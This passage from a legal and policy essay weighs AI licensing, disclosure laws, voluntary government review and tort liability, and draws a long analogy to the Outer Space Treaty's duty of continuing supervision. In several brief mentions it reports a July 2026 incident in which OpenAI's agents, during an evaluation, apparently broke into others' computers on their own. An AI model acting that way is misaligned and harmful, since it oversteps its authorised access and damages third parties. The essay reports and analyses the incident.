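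The offer attracts only companies that expect to lose lawsuits. A developer that thinks the courts will side with it, or that has little money to lose, can stay outside, and the most reckless developers may well be among them. How much the public gives up also depends on the kind of harm. Shavell's analysis suggests that the threat of lawsuits does little to prevent catastrophes, so giving it up in exchange for better precautions could be worthwhile. The threat works better against ordinary fraud and property damage, but Ball's shield would remove it for those harms too.

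The FRONTIER Act keeps the idea of licensed private verifiers but does not offer developers protection from lawsuits in return for taking part. Very large developers would have to participate, and the verifiers would get the protection instead.

### Europe's information powers

The European Union also lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval, but it gives a public body the power to investigate them. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the threshold for systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce any systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties are in addition to the documentation the Act requires for general-purpose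 models more widely.

The Act states most of this in general terms. A code of practice published in July 2025 turns them into specific commitments, including a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

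The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents and information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may request access through an API or by deeper technical means, including access to the source code. It can also fine developers and order them to withdraw a model. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

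California's officials depend largely on what a developer sends them, whereas the European Commission can examine the model. The European system is therefore closer to the continuing supervision in Article VI, even though it doesn't require a license at the start.

### Does a duty to publish stop anything?

The main objection to this approach is that disclosing a danger does not remove it. A developer in California could announce that it will take a large risk, explain why, and then take it, all while complying with SB 53. Incident reports come after the incident, so even one filed within 72 hours would not recover stolen weights. Roll Call reported that a safety group made a similar complaint about the June draft of the federal bill, saying it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

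Defenders reply that publication makes it harder for a company to abandon its safety promises. Before SB 53, a developer could make a voluntary promise and quietly drop it when a rival pulled ahead. Now the attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer breaks its published plan or lies about following it. Employees can compare the plan with what the company does, and the law protects them if they report a catastrophic danger. Officials also learn what goes wrong, which they need to know before they can write a sensible prohibition.

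This is a good reply when the published plan is specific. If a company promises to keep a model off its internal network until the model passes a named test, an outsider can find out whether it did. But SB 53 specifies only which subjects a plan must cover and lets developers decide how strict to be, so a cautious lawyer will advise a company to promise as little as possible, since a vague plan is hard to break. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for plans and by having IVOs judge whether the largest companies' plans are adequate.

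Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could keep a model in use while officials were uncertain about its risk, because the Secretary must at least make a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk before ordering a halt. Defenders accept this because most models will not cause a catastrophe and delaying them has drawbacks. Their approach depends on reports being honest and early enough for the Secretary to act in the rare case that a model would cause one.

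## The case for voluntary review, or for relying on existing law

President Trump opposes licensing AI developers and has also resisted milder federal legislation. His administration tests powerful models before release, but officially only when the developer agrees. Other opponents of licensing would rely mainly on existing law: lawsuits by people AI has harmed, prosecution of criminals who use it, and rules for particular uses such as lending or medicine. Many people support both approaches, since voluntary testing leaves existing law in place.

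### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Voluntary testing began well before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the government early access to models through CAISI since 2024, and other developers signed similar agreements in May 2026. According to NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, developers often hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that evaluators can see what a model can do.

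The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, wanted to build on these agreements. It endorsed a suggestion by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that developers share any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. Officials would have time to find threats and coordinate a response, and Congress would not need to pass a law. The institute feared that any regulatory choke point would become "a tool of political power" for a later administration.

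Trump signed an executive order on AI on June 2, 2026, after calling off a broader one he was due to sign on May 21. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump had heard objections from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Newsday quotes Trump saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead over China. An earlier outline gave the government 90 days with each model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), but the signed order allows up to 30 days.

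Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and other cyber tasks. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer may ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these outside organizations, which get the model early partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the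 model, so the public may wait longer. Press reports usually describe the 30 days as ending at public release.

Section 3 closes with a disclaimer. Nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order's test for a covered model measures only cyber ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall outside it. The order also sets no deadline for officials to answer a developer. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, adds that a developer would have little chance of challenging a designation based on classified tests.

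### A framework that only the participants can read

A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 the administration went through it with a group of companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google and reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The administration had still not published the framework by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

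The public therefore knows about the framework only through leaks. Nolan reports that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that neither of those last two terms was clearly defined. Under the framework, companies should submit a model for review by officials from several agencies when it is nearly ready to launch.

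Under one reported provision, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs during the review, and employees would have limited access to it. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If that is right, the framework would restrict internal deployment for up to a month, which goes further than most reporting laws. California, for example, only requires large developers to report on the risks of internal deployment.

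The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. Developers of open models would avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration largely left these developers out of the preview, so they had little chance to object.

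There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because adversaries could learn from a published hacking test what the government is worried about, and developers could train their models to pass or fail it. The case for hiding the list of participants, the length of a review or its legal basis is much weaker. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on September 1 to obtain that information (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise objects to judging AI by faith in institutions rather than by evidence others can verify.

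### Can a developer say no?

Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the fullest argument that the voluntary scheme is compulsory in practice. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company then withdrew the models. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Sam Altman publicly called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The broad release came on July 9, a day after Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission. Conner interprets the export controls as an implicit threat to every other developer.

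The framework also gives developers reasons to join. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy) points out that because the benchmark is classified, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by asking. Participants also get a say in who receives early access, which is commercially valuable. The White House has pressured holdouts too. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) describes it pressing Meta in June to submit its models.

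Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but people on the right make the same complaint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system a de facto involuntary licensing regime and adds that nobody, including the administration, seems to know what a company must do to get approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the closed-door arrangement seemed likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's rules.

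The order sets no penalty for developers that refuse review. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully require a permit without authority from a new or existing statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Export controls are a doubtful substitute because, as the Harvard Law Review notes, the rules would have needed a category covering model weights, and Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded the Biden-era rule that was to create one. A developer prepared to fight the government in court could therefore refuse.

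Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for voluntary review. But Britain does not have the leverage over an American company that the US government has. No developer seems to have openly refused the American review since the framework was finished, so the argument that a developer could refuse it remains untested.

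The scheme seems to be legally voluntary but expensive to refuse. A company that beat the government in court would still have lost weeks or months of sales, and would need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. Defenders of voluntary testing can fairly reply that the export controls caused this problem, since CAISI had tested models by agreement for about two years without it. But that reply holds only if the government refrains from using those controls against developers, and the order gives developers no enforceable right to stop it from doing so.

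Developers may have fewer protections here than under a license. By law, the FAA must decide on a launch application within 180 days, and an applicant it turns down can have a hearing and then go to court. Conner wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

People who want stronger oversight have a different objection. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the order but told CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, that the government must be able to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk. Under the framework, officials could examine a model for 30 days, conclude that it was dangerous, and then have to rely on persuasion or on a law meant for something else to stop its release.

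Voluntary review differs most from Article VI in that it might increase a state's exposure to foreign claims without giving it clear authority to prevent the harm. Under the due-care rule that applies outside space, a government that had tested a model and found a danger could no longer claim it did not know.

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that includes internal monitoring of models, outside audits and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. The White House announced no means of enforcing it, whereas a large developer that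 skipped its yearly audit under the FRONTIER Act would break the law.

### What does a review cost?

The most common argument against licensing is that it slows American companies while Chinese ones catch up. Trump holds this view, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), a geopolitical risk assessment, applies it to his own administration. It warns that the limits on releases in June could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win foreign markets.

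Thirteen days passed between the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and its broad launch. A delay of that length is a nuisance to a company whose rivals release models every few months, but it does little harm to the country's competitive position. A full 30-day review would hurt the developer more, especially if it could submit only a nearly finished model, because it would have little work left to do during the review. Delay can also harm safety, since a model that finds security flaws can help defenders fix them, and most defenders would have to wait for it. The early access for trusted partners seems meant to reduce this harm.

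China requires prior approval, and its developers have still stayed close enough to the American frontier to worry Washington, which undercuts the claim that such approval is fatal to an industry. Even allowing for China's narrower tests, the evidence supports short reviews with a fixed end much better than it supports no review. The cost argument is stronger against an open-ended wait, such as the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill.

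### Regulating uses instead of models

A second argument is that nobody can define dangerous AI development well enough to license it. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, has compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and he would regulate the bomb rather than the motor. Governor Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in a high-risk setting.

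The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this argument a more technical basis in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). They pointed out that a model writing a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to willing customers or to the targets of a fraud. Testing the model alone therefore cannot establish whether writing the email is safe, because that depends on how the email is used. They favored putting more defenses where the harm occurs, for example in email filters.

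Relying on existing law is the right approach for many ordinary harms. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans must already obey laws against lending discrimination, and a banking regulator is better placed than an AI licensing office to spot violations.

Regulating how AI models are used works badly for the July incident at OpenAI, which happened during an evaluation, before anybody had put the model to a regulated use. Rules for uses also don't address the theft of a model's weights.

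The problem of definition is real but less decisive than it sounds. The FAA exempts amateur rockets from launch licensing and defines them by the total push of their motors and by whether they can climb above 150 kilometers. Those limits are crude, but they track the danger fairly well, because a more powerful rocket can fall on people farther away. Computing power tracks an AI model's abilities less closely, and less closely still as developers learn to do more with the same computation. A legislature could combine a limit on computing power with tests of ability, as the executive order tries to do for hacking, but it would have to keep revising both.

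### Licensing software and speech

In the United States, a license for AI might also be unconstitutional. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to stop somebody from publishing something in advance, which lawyers call a prior restraint, even if it could punish the publication later. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, challenged rules that made him get a license before posting encryption software online. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the source code was speech and that the license was a prior restraint. (The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing, and the government loosened the rules before the judges could rule again.)

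Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson extended this kind of reasoning to AI in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They argued that the First Amendment protects much of what AI programs produce, largely because people have a right to receive information and to use such programs in their own speech.

The courts have not gone that far. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was partly speech, but it let a judge ban a website from posting the program because the ban targeted what the program did. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Model weights seem harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's source code, since programmers read source code to learn how a method works and nobody reads a model's billions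 of numbers for that purpose.

The constitutional argument is therefore strongest against a ban on publishing open weights, and weak against rules on guarding a data center or on running a hazardous model inside a company. Even where the argument applies, it may not rule out licensing. In a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court said that a licensing scheme must provide quick decisions and prompt access to a judge, and must put the burden of proof on the censor. Congress could write such safeguards into an AI law. The present framework has a secret standard and no deadline for officials, so if it really is compulsory, it would probably be harder to defend in court than a licensing statute with those safeguards.

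Space regulators have faced a version of this problem. American licenses for imaging satellites have allowed the government to order an operator to stop taking pictures for national security reasons, and news organizations objected that this was a prior restraint. During the war in Afghanistan in 2001, the government instead bought exclusive rights to one company's images of the country, so the courts did not have to rule on the objection.

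### Are the courts enough?

Trump's answer to the misuse of AI is prosecution. Section 4 of the order directs the attorney general to prioritize hacking and similar crimes that involve AI, and in September he told reporters that if people used frontier models for ill, "we are going to nab them". Prosecution may deter criminals, but it puts little pressure on careless developers.

Civil lawsuits put pressure on developers. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused their loss. The best argument for relying on courts is probably that they decide this after the accident, when they know what went wrong and can read the company's internal emails. A licensing office has to predict the accident without either advantage.

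The July incident has already produced such cases. Duball describes a class action accusing OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law. The plaintiffs argue that the company cannot escape liability by saying its agents acted on their own. California has since sued as well. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the breach. Such evidence could help prove negligence. Developers are paying attention to the legal risk, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" before selling shares to the public.

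Courts usually act only after somebody is hurt, but defenders of liability argue that fear of a judgment changes behavior beforehand. On Shavell's analysis, that holds for most harms but not for catastrophes. A company that would go bankrupt after a $50 billion disaster has little extra reason to prevent a $500 billion one.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has tried to repair this weakness. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that courts punish near misses. If an AI agent did $1 million of damage in an accident that could easily have cost billions, the developer would pay about $1 million under the usual rules. Weil would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took, so that it would pay for that risk while it could still afford to. He would also make developers liable for some harms without proof of carelessness,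 and require them to carry insurance.

Weil's plan is the strongest version of the case for liability, but it would need new law, so it gives little support to those who say existing law is enough. It also depends on a smaller accident happening first. A judge would then have to estimate how likely the larger disaster had been, which is much the same guess that opponents of licensing do not trust an agency to make.

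Many advocates of liability see it as a complement to regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants "robust legal liability" together with regulation and a change in the race between developers. Shavell also concluded that controlling serious risks requires both liability and regulation. American launch law already combines them, since an operator with a valid FAA license can still have to pay for damage its rocket causes.

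## Does the duty oblige a state to supervise everything?

A government considering a duty like Article VI for AI would want to know how much of the industry it would have to supervise. Space lawyers disagree about how much Article VI requires. On a narrow reading, each state chooses which private activities need a license and may leave the rest unsupervised. On a broad reading, everything a private company does in space needs some kind of permission and some checking afterward. The United States has never settled the question, and its companies have flown missions that no agency has clear power to supervise.

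### When a state answers for a private company

Outside space, a state is not normally responsible for a private company's acts. Schaefer (2017), in *Statement of Matthew P. Schaefer*, told senators that a state is responsible when it has a strong link to the company, such as official direction or effective control. Courts set a high threshold for this link. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Nicaraguan contras, but it did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States because the country had not controlled the operations in which they committed them.

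A state can also be responsible for failing to take due care. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the initial attack was not Iran's act, but that Iran had broken its duty to protect the embassy. Under this standard, called due diligence, a state's responsibility depends on the effort its officials made, not on whether harm occurred. In 2025 the court applied the standard to climate change, advising that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters.

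If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Brazilian hospital's computers in July 2026, Brazil would have to show, under the ordinary rule, that American officials knew or should have known of the danger and did too little about it. Under a treaty that copied Article VI, it would only have to show that an American company had done something the treaty forbade.

The duty to supervise is separate, and it applies even to companies that never break the treaty.

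The law on seabed mining is less strict. A state that sponsors a mining company must ensure that the company follows the rules, but an international tribunal advised in 2011 that this is only a duty of due diligence. A state with suitable laws and reasonable enforcement does not have to pay for damage that its company causes. Negotiators on AI could copy either model. Article VI is better for the countries that suffer the damage, whereas the seabed rule gives a government more reward for supervising well.

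### The narrow reading

Montgomery (2018) argued in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity* that Article VI binds no American company until Congress passes a law to carry it out. American courts distinguish between self-executing treaties, which take effect as domestic law by themselves, and treaties that commit the country to do something later. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court refused to let the president make state courts obey a ruling of the International Court of Justice. The United States had agreed to comply with such rulings, but Congress had not passed a law to carry out that commitment.

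Montgomery, a space lawyer, finds the same kind of promise in Article VI. It says private activities "shall require" authorization, so someone still has to set up the authorization, and Congress decides what to license. She also cites Arthur Goldberg, the chief American negotiator, who told senators in 1967 that the only self-executing provisions were those he had pointed out, which did not include Article VI. She concludes that the FAA is not allowed to keep a company out of space just because nobody regulates what it plans to do there.

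This is a strong argument about American law. However, Schaefer notes that Congress has told the Department of Transportation to apply the launch statute consistently with American treaty obligations, which arguably lets the FAA take Article VI into account. Even if Montgomery is right, the United States could still be breaking its promise to other countries by leaving its companies unsupervised, an issue her paper expressly leaves aside.

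Ground Based Space Matters' blog post *By the Outer Space Treaty's Own Terms, The U.S. Complies* argues that the treaty leaves each state to define "authorization", "continuing supervision" and "activities". On this reading, a state may authorize an activity with a license, a registration or even an exemption, and may inspect it daily, annually or only after an accident. It may also decide which activities need authorization at all. By the post's example, if Congress sees no need to license harp playing in orbit, an unlicensed harpist does not put the United States in breach.

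Montgomery also cites James Dunstan, another space lawyer, who points out that a state that chooses not to regulate an activity is still internationally responsible for the damage the activity causes. On this view, the treaty already provides a remedy for lax supervision, and a sensible legislature would regulate only the activities that could cost the state a lot of money.

### The broad reading

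Paul Dembling, NASA's general counsel and a member of the American delegation, took the opposite view in 1967. He wrote that Article VI would prohibit "strictly private, unregulated activity" in space, however common private activity became. Montgomery gives this little weight because Dembling did not discuss self-execution. That objection is fair as a matter of American law, but Dembling was describing the treaty obligation.

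States' later practice also supports the broad reading. Under the usual rules of interpretation, such practice can help establish what a treaty means. Von der Dunk (2019), in *Scoping National Space Law*, surveyed the laws of 28 states, counting Hong Kong separately from China. He concluded that "national activities" include all private space activities over which a state has jurisdiction, either because its nationals carry them out or because they are conducted from its territory, ships or aircraft.

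His survey is better evidence about whose activities a state must supervise than about which kinds of activity. Sixteen of the 28 states have a general law on private space activity. Five regulate only launches, two only remote sensing and one only the mining of space resources, while three only register space objects. The United States has separate laws for particular sectors. Von der Dunk thinks that states with unusual laws mostly saw no need for anything more comprehensive, which is plausible for a country with no satellite industry. But a state that licenses everything may do so by choice, not because it believes the treaty requires it.

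A 2013 UN General Assembly resolution, which von der Dunk also cites, is more specific. It recommends that national laws cover launch, return, launch sites and "the operation and control of space objects in orbit". That last phrase would cover a private space station or a satellite that repairs other satellites. But the resolution is only a recommendation, and it includes the words "as appropriate".

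### Which reading fits the text?

The broad reading of the duty's coverage fits the text better. Article VI refers to "the activities of non-governmental entities in outer space" and makes no exceptions. Montgomery is right that it does not say "all", but if a sign read "The vehicles in this garage require a permit", drivers could not choose which vehicles it covered.

The argument from damages does not justify the narrow reading. The article's first sentence makes states responsible for private activities, and its second requires authorization and supervision. If accepting liability for damage were enough, the second sentence would add nothing.

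The harpist example doesn't prove much either. A license for a space station can cover what people ordinarily do aboard it. Schaefer would allow an express exception for activities like brushing teeth, but not a blanket exception for whole industries, because even a harmless business can cause trouble. His example is a lunar brewery that lands a few meters from another country's base.

The narrow side has the better argument on how closely a state must watch. Schaefer takes "supervision" to mean monitoring and "continuing" to mean repeated. He thinks Congress could satisfy both words by making each company report once a year and whenever its plans materially change. This is much less than most people would expect from the phrase "continuing supervision", but it is more than Montgomery's example of an agency that gets involved only after an accident, which is hard to call continuing supervision.

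A state therefore has to supervise every private space activity, but it may supervise most of them lightly. Supervision should be closer where the danger is greater, since the state must also ensure that its companies comply with the rest of the treaty. A yearly letter might be enough for a small research satellite, but it would not be enough for a spacecraft that approaches other countries' satellites every week.

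### The gap in American supervision

The three American space regulators license launches, radio frequencies and remote sensing. None has general authority over satellite servicing, manufacturing in orbit, private space stations or work on the Moon. When Congress extended the FAA's powers to reentry in 1998, it indicated that those powers did not cover operations in orbit.

The FAA has sometimes tried to fill the gap with its review of payloads, the cargo that rockets carry. Under the launch statute, it can stop a payload that needs no other license if launching it would jeopardize, among other things, American foreign policy interests. Montgomery reports that in 1999 the FAA declined to clear a nuclear-powered space tug because it could find no agency that would supervise the tug in orbit. In 2016 it cleared a lunar lander built by the company Moon Express, reasoning that it could enforce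 the promises in the company's application, but it warned that later missions might need a new law.

Officials who lack a suitable power tend to stretch one they have. Something similar happened in AI in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. This hurts companies as well as governments, because companies cannot tell in advance whether an agency will claim or disclaim authority over their project.

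In July 2026, the FCC disclaimed a duty to supervise everything. Reflect Orbital, an American startup, wanted to test Eärendil-1, a satellite that would unfold a mirror 18 meters on a side to shine sunlight onto patches of ground at night. According to The Space Review's *Getting to yes—or no*, the patches would be a few kilometers across and could be as bright as under a full moon, and the company plans as many as 50,000 satellites. Astronomers warned that the light could ruin observations, dazzle pilots and damage the eyes of people looking through telescopes.

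The FCC approved the satellite anyway and held that operating the mirror was "beyond the Commission's authority". The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026) sets precise conditions on radio use. On one frequency, for example, the satellite may transmit to a ground station in Iceland no more than 42% of the time. The mirror's effects are treated much less strictly. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the license includes a commitment to coordinate with NASA and the National Science Foundation to protect astronomy.

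The better view is that the United States does not meet its duty under Article VI by supervising only the radio use of a satellite whose main risk has nothing to do with radio. A defender could say that the satellite has a license and a supervisor, and that the treaty does not specify what a license must cover. But the state must also ensure that private activities comply with the treaty, including its rules on due regard for other countries' interests in space and on consulting them about harmful interference. Argentine and Spanish astronomical societies were among those objecting to Eärendil-1, and an agency that cannot consider the mirror can do little to protect those countries from it.

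Several attempts to close the gap have failed. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) traces them to a 2015 law that ordered the Obama administration to propose a solution. The administration chose the Transportation Department, but congressional Republicans preferred Commerce. A bill giving Commerce the job almost passed in 2018, and another effort stalled in 2023.

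Meanwhile, three companies launched Moon landers, and a Northrop Grumman subsidiary docked with two aging satellites to extend their lives. So the gap has not stopped new activities, although companies complain that it discourages investors. It has also left opponents of a mission with no agency that can hear their whole case.

### The Space Commerce Certification

The Trump administration is trying to fill the gap without a new law. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026), published in March, proposes a Space Commerce Certification. An American company with a novel mission could apply to the office, which would share the application with the FAA, the FCC, NASA and the departments responsible for defense and foreign affairs. Applying would be voluntary and free.

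The office would normally have to decide within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagreed. It would presume approval and could refuse a certificate on only four grounds:

- The company is unlikely to keep its commitments, or unable to.
- The mission could harm national security.
- It could put the United States in breach of its international obligations or damage foreign relations.
- It could create unacceptable dangers to the public or to operations in space.

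For the last three, the office would first have to conclude that conditions on the certificate could not adequately reduce the risk. An agency that objected would also have to show that its proposed condition or refusal would work and that no less restrictive measure would be enough. Taylor Jordan, who runs the office, told Congress that the government would have to justify a "no", instead of "forcing the innovator to beg for a 'yes'", according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Director Jordan Testifies on OSC's "Space Commerce Certification"* (2026).

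These grounds might not have helped the astronomers much. A danger to pilots would count, but damage to astronomy or wildlife probably would not, unless it became a diplomatic problem.

Under the plan's annex, which covers continuing supervision in three short paragraphs, officials would generally rely on "periodic attestations, limited reporting, or other non-intrusive means". They would look more closely after a material change in the mission, credible signs that the company was breaking its commitments, or a new concern about security, foreign policy or public safety. The annex does not mention routine inspections. On Schaefer's reading of Article VI, regular attestations would probably be enough for a low-risk mission.

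If a company did not correct a violation, the office could make a formal finding against it or revoke the certificate. The plan does not give the office its own power to impose fines. It suggests that the FCC could make compliance with the certificate a condition of a radio license and enforce that condition, and that the FAA "may be able to" act against a payload operator. Either agency could decline to take part.

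The plan's main weakness under the treaty is that certification is optional, while Article VI provides that private activities "shall require" authorization. For companies that don't apply, the annex says only that Commerce may work with other agencies to keep itself informed about their novel activities. On the broad reading, the plan improves American compliance only for the companies that volunteer, while on the narrow reading the United States was already complying.

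Jordan seems to accept part of this criticism. Morgan Lewis' *OSC Moves Ahead with Certification Framework for Novel Commercial Space Missions* (2026), a law firm's summary, says he acknowledged that fully closing the gap may take powers only Congress can grant. The firm also lists liability, public participation and independent enforcement as unresolved. According to Aerospace America, Representative Zoe Lofgren worried at the July hearing that taxpayers would pay if a novel mission went wrong. Representative Valerie Foushee asked how the office could take on more work when the White House had proposed cutting its budget by 80%.

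Critics of regulation also have doubts about certification. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warned that a scheme meant to streamline approvals could complicate them if the FAA and FCC still conducted their own reviews after a company was certified.

The scheme is still at an early stage. In November 2026 the Office of Space Commerce chose four companies for a pilot and published a draft application form for comment, according to its *Space Commerce Certification* page. The office's *SCC "Frequently Asked Questions"* explains that a pilot certificate would probably contain recommended best practices, which sounds closer to advice than to supervision.

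### Wording a duty for AI

Article VI covers activities in outer space and mostly excludes those on the ground. AI has no such physical boundary. If negotiators simply replaced "outer space" with "artificial intelligence", the broad reading would require permission for a school's homework chatbot. Governments would find that absurd and adopt the narrow reading, under which a legislature could license almost nothing and still claim to comply. An AI treaty should therefore apply only to a small group of developers and models, and cover everything those developers do with those models.

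The treaty should explicitly mention training, testing, the storage of weights and internal deployment (use inside the company), whether or not the developer ever plans a release. Otherwise, a state could license only public releases, as the United States licenses a satellite's radio but not its mirror, and insist that it had met its duty. China's approval rules already leave out models that a company does not offer to the public.

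A treaty should also set a minimum for what counts as "continuing" supervision. A yearly report may suit a satellite that does the same thing for a decade, but an AI developer can train a model, use it for months and replace it between two reports. California already expects a summary of the risks from internal use about every three months. The treaty could adopt that as its minimum and add prompt notice of serious incidents and a right to inspect.

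*Open-weight release* is harder to supervise because it ends the developer's control over the model. A satellite operator can usually still send commands to its satellite, and the state can order it to do so. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them or see what most users do with them, so no state could provide "continuing supervision" of that model. The state can still examine the model before publication, and afterward it can require the developer to report newly discovered dangers and withhold further versions.

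The treaty would also have to specify how long the state's responsibility lasts. A state that was responsible forever for anything anyone did with a published model would have a strong reason to ban open weights. But if responsibility ended at publication, a developer could free its government of all responsibility by uploading the weights. A reasonable compromise would make the state responsible for its decision to permit publication, including for dangers that a competent examination would have found, but not for every crime that others later commit with the model. For published weights, this would replace Article VI's strict rule with something closer to the seabed rule.

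*New activities* caused the American gap, and they will appear faster in AI than in space. Montgomery prefers that Congress name each activity it wants to regulate, so that companies know what the law forbids. Schaefer warns against lists because nobody can predict the next business, and any activity missing from the list would not be covered. To address both concerns, a treaty could use a general phrase, such as "the training, storage, use and transfer of covered models", followed by examples that do not limit it. Each state could then publish more detailed rules for its own companies.

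A broad definition would not help if no agency had the power to apply it. The FCC understood what Eärendil-1 was for, but thought that Congress had given it authority only over radio. Each state that joins an AI treaty should have to give one public body authority over any covered activity that no other agency supervises.

Two other parts of Article VI would need changes. The article requires states to ensure that companies comply with "the present Treaty", which works because the treaty contains other rules. Schaefer reduces those rules to five questions about a private mission, such as whether it would contaminate a celestial body or interfere with another country's activities. An AI treaty with no rules of its own would leave supervisors with nothing to check. Even a short list of rules, such as protecting weights from theft and keeping models out of other people's computers, would give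 them an initial set of things to check.

A treaty may not bind American companies until Congress acts, so it should set a deadline for national legislation. It should also state that authorization must be compulsory. Otherwise a government could offer a voluntary review, like the one in Trump's 2026 executive order on AI, and claim to have complied.

### Does human rights law already require regulation?

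The discussion so far assumes that states would have to agree to a new duty. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They base this on the precautionary principle and the right to life together. The precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious and irreversible harm. The right to life obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them.

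Case law gives good support to the part about private dangers. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish dump near Istanbul and killed 39 people living beside it. The European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible in 2004, and ruled that a state's regulations must govern the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities. This wording is close to that of Article VI, and the court derived the requirement from the right to life, without a specific treaty on rubbish dumps.

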